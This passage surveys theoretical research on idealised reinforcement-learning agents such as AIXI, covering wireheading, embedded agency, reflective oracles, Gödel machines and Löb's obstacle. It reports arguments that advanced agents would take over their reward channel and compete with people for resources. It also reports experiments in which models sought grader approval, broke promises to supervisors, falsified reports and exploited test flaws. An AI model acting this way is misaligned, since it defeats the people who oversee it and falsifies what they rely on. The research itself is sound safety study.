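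Death counts as a reward of 0, so the agent avoids it if all rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, all rewards lie between −1 and 0, and no outcome is better than death. In the earlier example, ten cycles of honest work now bring a total of −3, while tampering brings −1 whether or not shutdown follows after the fifth cycle, so shutdown no longer deters the agent. An action that killed it at once would bring 0, the best result available. If the agent used ordinary probabilities, which add up to 1, the shift would not change its choices.

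The results that Martin and colleagues proved about seeking and avoiding certain death concern AIμ, the agent that knows its environment. AIXI has to estimate the danger, and its estimates are subject to a selection effect because it never observes its own death. Suppose one environment has a 10% chance of killing the agent in every cycle, and another is identical but safe. Each cycle that AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 44 cycles, this relative weight has fallen to about 1% of its initial value, even if the danger is real.

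This growing confidence applies only to the actions AIXI takes. If it always stays away from a cliff, it may continue to believe that jumping would kill it. Likewise, if it had never tried tampering, it might continue to expect bad consequences from doing so. An agent that had survived many risky attempts would expect less and less harm from them.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward range as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough, before it could make itself much more intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to end its existence would be hard.

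### Three proposed remedies

Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), proposed that the agent should value the state of the world rather than its inputs. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history and calculates utility from that model. Suppose its job is to keep a room warm. If it programs a delusion box to show a high temperature, its model contains a cold room and a box displaying a false reading, and it calculates utility from the cold room. However, designers have to specify "the room" before the agent has learned a model in which to find it. Hibbard accepted that this requires prior assumptions about the environment, so the method can't work in every computable world, as AIXI is meant to. He thought it should work for machines that people build for the physical world.

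In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Tom Everitt and Hutter kept the reward but had the agent treat it as evidence about a true utility function that it doesn't know. The agent could still fake this evidence to convince itself that its goal was an easy one, so Everitt and Hutter allow only actions that pass a consistency test. The rewards that the agent predicts from its model of the world must match those it predicts from its beliefs about the goal. For example, suppose the agent considers two goals equally likely, and a certain state satisfies only one of them. Its beliefs about the goal give a reward of 1 in that state a probability of one half. If it plans to reach that state and cover the sensor with a fake signal, its model of the world gives the same reward a probability of 1. The two predictions disagree, so the test excludes the plan.

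Everitt and Hutter proved that this removes the incentive to wirehead, and designers don't have to list forbidden actions. But the agent needs sensible initial beliefs about what the goal might be, and a way to judge the state of the world without relying on the reward. Enough useful actions must also pass the test.

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter described BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic AI", in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). BoMAI still maximizes reward but has little time to gain from tampering. In the earlier example, honest work brings 2.1 and tampering 2 over a horizon of three cycles, but with four cycles honest work brings 2.8 and tampering 3. BoMAI counts only the rewards of the current episode, during which it is in a sealed room with a human operator. Opening the door ends the episode, so nothing BoMAI could bring about in the outside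 world can raise its reward in time.

BoMAI's world-model must also reflect this. If the model wrongly predicted that outside events could affect current rewards, BoMAI would have a reason to influence those events. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter use a prior that favors models needing little memory, and assume that a model of the room alone needs less memory than one that also tracks the outside world. Under this assumption, BoMAI eventually has no incentive to seek power outside the room. The result doesn't cover the early period of learning, and it doesn't rule out BoMAI deceiving the operator inside the room.

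### The case that advanced agents would intervene

By 2022 Hutter had co-written a much less reassuring argument than his comparison with hard drugs. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as the number on the box or as the number the camera reads. All its data fit both explanations, but it can tell them apart by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

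The agent loses little by running the experiment, whichever explanation is true, and learns from it that its reward depends on the camera. From then on, it does best by controlling what the camera sees and keeping anyone from interfering. Since it can always make its control slightly more secure, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect it to compete with people for energy and other resources, and to win if it is capable enough.

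They explicitly assume that the agent generates hypotheses at least as well as a human and decides rationally whether an experiment is worth doing. They also assume that it does not start with a strong bias against the camera explanation, and that its possible actions are rich enough to make intervention feasible.

AIXI satisfies the first two assumptions by definition, because it considers every computable hypothesis and calculates exactly what an experiment is worth. The assumption about bias may not hold, because one of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors could keep AIXI to a policy of honest work, so that it never ran the experiment. So no theorem can show that AIXI tampers under every universal prior. But designers would need to know the honest policy to construct such a prior.

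### Do trained systems aim at reward?

Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues against applying conclusions about ideal agents to trained ones. AIXI aims at reward because Hutter defined it that way. In most reinforcement learning, the training procedure uses reward to adjust a network, strengthening whatever computations led to the reward. The resulting network may have no concept of reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of a level, and it learned to run to the right, which would give it no reason to use a delusion box.

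Turner's objection does not affect the results on AIXI, but it means that only experiments can show whether a trained system resembles AIXI in this respect. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, accept that a model can earn high reward without representing it. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior is guided by its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

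Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about what graders and users prefer by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. The difference in the copies' behavior shows whose preference the model follows. Telling the model what the grader prefers is a poor test, because a capable model may recognize the test. One model in their study sided with users on the grounds that graders would reward it for doing so. The team checked the training method on three models that it had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each had been trained to please.

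The team then tested several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Over the run, the model sided more and more with the grader on coding style, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, reports the same pattern in a task where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

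Cheating in training had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its tests. That version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. A weaker cheater based on another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

These experiments can't confirm or refute Ring and Orseau's argument, which starts from an agent that maximizes reward by definition. But they make that starting point more relevant to trained systems, because reward-seeking appeared and grew in a model that nobody had designed to seek reward. The evidence comes only from versions without safety training, and mostly from coding tasks. Doing what a grader prefers is also very different from seizing control of the grader. The o3 versions often searched for grading scripts and read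 them, in up to a third of samples on some tests, but reading a script doesn't change the reward. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid modification. The difference would matter if the model could tamper with its reward, since only the first would gain from a high reward in itself.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that training could produce reward-seeking because working out what the grader wants is a general strategy that earns reward in many environments. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy mathematical model, where reasoning about reward can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common,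 and test it on several models and training methods. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motivations closely related to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible outcomes of training and carry different risks, so a result about an agent that maximizes a reward number may not apply to them.

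## Can these agents reason about themselves and a world that contains them?

Hutter's agent and environment are separate computers, and neither can read or change the other's work tape. AIXI is therefore a dualistic agent: it is outside its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. A real machine would be an embedded agent, a part of the world it reasons about, and other things in that world could change it.

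*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so the world can damage her, she can rebuild herself, and there may be copies of her elsewhere. Demski and Garrabrant call AIXI "a bit of a foil". It is a precise theory of how Alexei works, and they want an equally precise theory of Emmy.

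### The anvil problem

AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as given, so none describes a world in which something interferes with how AIXI calculates those actions. AIXI might therefore drop an anvil on the computer that runs it to see what happens, which is called the anvil problem.

AIXI estimates the probability that its percepts will stop, but it has no particular reason to connect this with the computer in front of it. A program that simulates the laws of physics and takes AIXI's actions as outside input would predict that the robot's arm keeps responding to those actions after the anvil has crushed the computer.

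Better hypotheses would not remove the danger entirely, because an agent that learns only from experience can't learn from a mistake that shuts it down for good. Hutter remarked in his 2003 chapter that a robot's batteries may run flat before the robot can learn to recharge them.

In *Anvil Problem*, Fox mentions a possible repair to how AIXI behaves after its body performs an action it did not choose. Ordinarily, AIXI would treat that action as its own. Under the repair, it ignores the record of its past actions and recalculates what it would have chosen in each cycle. If engineers then tamper harmlessly with its circuits, AIXI finds a mismatch between its choices and its arm's movements, which it explains as a law of the environment. From this it could infer that an anvil would make the mismatch permanent. The repair depends on engineers giving such lessons before AIXI can do itself serious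 harm. It is also less clear whether the repair would work for a real machine, which could only approximate AIXI and might mistake its own earlier errors for interference.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI is also uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses can describe a world that contains it. One obvious fix is to have the hypotheses predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed it would fail, but Wyeth (2025), in a post of the same title, reported finding no solid formal proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent.

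Joint AIXI applies the universal prior to the whole history, including its own actions, and then plans much as AIXI does. Its actions therefore become evidence about the world. Suppose one program gave a probability of 0.9 to the action the agent has just taken, and another gave it 0.3. The action triples the weight of the first program relative to the second before any percept arrives. In ordinary AIXI, the action wouldn't change the weights, because the programs don't predict actions.

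Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI's predictions in about the simplest environment possible, where each percept copies the preceding action. They proved that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the predictor assigns to a matching percept does not converge to 1. No program can compute such a sequence. Ordinary AIXI learns the pattern whatever the actions, because the copying program is one of its hypotheses.

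Normalizing the predictor's probabilities is a small change that restores much of the learning. These probabilities, like AIXI's, can add up to less than 1, and normalizing divides them by their total. For example, probabilities of 0.6 for a percept of 1 and 0.2 for a percept of 0 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter proved that the normalized predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but this is an open problem.

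Both proofs let an adversary choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because the agent's planning is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual guarantees don't cover the actions it chooses. But joint AIXI might never choose the troublesome sequence, so the negative result doesn't prove that it fails. The positive result doesn't prove that it acts well either, since, like Hutter's convergence result for AIXI, it covers only the actions the agent takes.

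### Reflective oracles

Game theorists had met a similar problem with players who try to predict each other. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game can learn to predict one another if each initially gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) why it is difficult to meet. Suppose player 1's best strategy is missing from the list of strategies player 2 considers possible. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs, and therefore player 2's best strategy, which may now be missing from player 1's list. Adding that one changes player 1's best strategy, and so on. A satisfactory list must already contain the best strategies for players who use that list.

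Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, make such a list possible. A reflective oracle is allowed to randomize, so it can answer questions about programs that consult it. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes at random half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 50%, and at that boundary the rules allow the oracle to give either answer.

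If AIXI and the programs in its hypotheses can all consult such an oracle, one of these programs can carry out AIXI's own calculations. AIXI can then consider worlds that contain itself or other agents like it.

In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used this idea to address the grain-of-truth problem. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, write that the earlier paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also contains a best strategy for any reasonable prior over the class.

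When such players know the rules of a repeated game, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. This holds even for games like matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so a predictable player loses. Wyeth and colleagues find this particularly surprising because the players' definition doesn't require them to randomize. Players who don't know the rules also converge to an approximate equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acting for a while as if it were true.

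All these strategies are limit-computable, which means a computer can approximate them ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close it has come. There are also many possible reflective oracles and no standard one, so choosing one is somewhat arbitrary, much like choosing a universal machine. Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent approach to embedded agency, but they consider its unlimited computing power a serious limitation. An agent that can already do any calculation it needs has no use for a faster processor, so the theory doesn't explain how a real machine should think about improving itself.

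### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues, including Hutter, go further in treating the agent as part of its world. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and what it learns about itself can change its beliefs about others.

This matters when an agent meets a copy of itself. Suppose two copies must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting scores higher whichever choice the other makes. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's may cooperate. If the copies choose alike with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p),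 so cooperating is better when p is above about 71%.

Philosophers call the first, more orthodox way of reasoning causal decision theory and the second evidential decision theory. A causal theorist would object that the agent's choice doesn't make its copy cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues reply that an embedded agent should take real similarities into account, and they derive its expectation that other agents are similar to it from the universal prior. The prior gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents because part of one agent's description can be reused for the other.

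For this to work, the agent's hypotheses must include universes whose inhabitants use the same method of prediction. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which is an alternative to reflective oracles. They also prove that, given a grain of truth, their agents converge to nearly optimal behavior according to each agent's own beliefs, though those beliefs may again be wrong about actions the agent never takes. These agents are also ideals, because they start from a universal prior over all computable universes, and no physical computer could use that prior exactly.

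### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts from a limited computer and includes its own code in what it reasons about. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, objects that AIXItl searches for proofs with a fixed procedure that it can never improve. AIXItl therefore keeps its slowdown however long it runs, and he estimates that this slowdown is typically by a factor far above 10^1000.

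A Gödel machine begins with two programs running side by side. One acts in the environment by any method its designers choose, even AIXItl. The other looks for proofs that some rewrite of the machine's code would be useful. It works from axioms about:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- the cost of computation and the inputs that count as rewards
- whatever the designers know about the environment
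- the machine's initial code, including the proof searcher itself
- the utility function, such as expected total reward over the machine's remaining life

The machine can contain a full description of its own code without circularity, since programs that print their own text are possible.

The proof searcher tests many small programs that write proofs and propose rewrites. It gives each a starting probability P, higher for shorter programs, and runs it for up to 2^i × P steps in phase i. A program with P = 1/1,024 gets up to one step in phase 10 and up to 1,024 in phase 20. The programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is currently in memory, so they can't insert an incorrect step.

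The search succeeds when a program proves a target theorem, which has this form:

u(switch to the new program at time t) > u(keep running the current code at time t)

Here u is the machine's expected utility. The machine checks that time t has not passed, waits until then and hands control to the new program, which can overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher. It can even replace the utility function, but only if the machine has proved that doing so is better according to the old one. This rule protects the machine from adopting a worthless goal. But if its utility is the total of its reward inputs, the rule doesn't stop it from seizing control of those inputs, as an agent with a delusion box would.

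Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem addresses the worry that the machine might accept a small improvement and miss a larger one. The current code would keep searching, so the utility of running it already includes any better rewrite the machine would find later. If waiting were better, the target theorem would be false, so the machine rewrites itself only when switching now beats waiting. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent. They must also be true, because consistent axioms can still describe the hardware incorrectly.

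The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. "Optimal" is relative to the axioms and the initial proof searcher, and the machine ignores any useful change it can't prove useful with the time and memory it has. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments no target theorem is provable. This doesn't trouble him, because he thinks humans couldn't do much in such cases either.

### Löb's theorem and trust in future proofs

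A more specific difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. When P is "0 = 1", this means that a system that could prove its own reliability about P could also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that it is reliable about this statement.

Demski and Garrabrant show how Löb's theorem can lead an agent that reasons about its own actions to choose badly. The agent can take $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this brings more money, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If P were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in formal logic an "if" statement with a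 false condition counts as true. So the agent can prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove P itself, so given enough time to search, it takes the $5.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an agent wants to build a successor that acts only on proofs that its actions are safe. A human engineer would reason that whatever the successor proves is true, so its actions will be safe. If the successor uses the same axioms as the agent, the agent can't reason this way, because it would have to prove that its own axioms are reliable. It could check any individual proof, but it has to approve the successor before those proofs exist.

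Assuming that future proofs are reliable creates a different problem. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a button at some time. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, so waiting seems safe. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

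One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. An agent can prove that a weaker system is reliable, but each rewrite moves it down a level, so an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself in this way only seven times. Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of systems in which each can prove the next one reliable for a limited class of statements, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before time t". This allows unlimited rewrites for some goals, including suitable sums of discounted rewards. Fallenstein and Soares still considered finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

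Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine can't prove that another Gödel machine with the same axioms will make only good rewrites. It can't even rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they are, it can prove anything, and might by luck adopt the best possible rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine can't prove that any action is strictly better than staying as it is.

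That conclusion seems too broad. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a machine that could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever forever but earns nothing while it does other calculations. Switching to a lever-pressing program brings the maximum in every remaining cycle, while waiting loses at least one cycle's reward, whatever the machine might prove later. The machine can establish this without relying on its future proofs. Löb's theorem also doesn't undermine the global optimality theorem, because that theorem applies only once the machine has found a proof.

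So the obstacle does not defeat Schmidhuber's design, but it limits the rewrites that matter most for continued self-improvement. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of making part of the proof searcher twice as fast. But a faster searcher helps only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the machine has trouble proving that they are. His comparison with humans is weak here, because an engineer who trusted the axioms would readily approve the faster searcher.

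The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, replaces proofs with tests. A coding agent built on a language model rewrites its own code, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. This avoids the Löb obstacle but gives up Schmidhuber's guarantee, since a rewrite that passes the tests may still do harm elsewhere.
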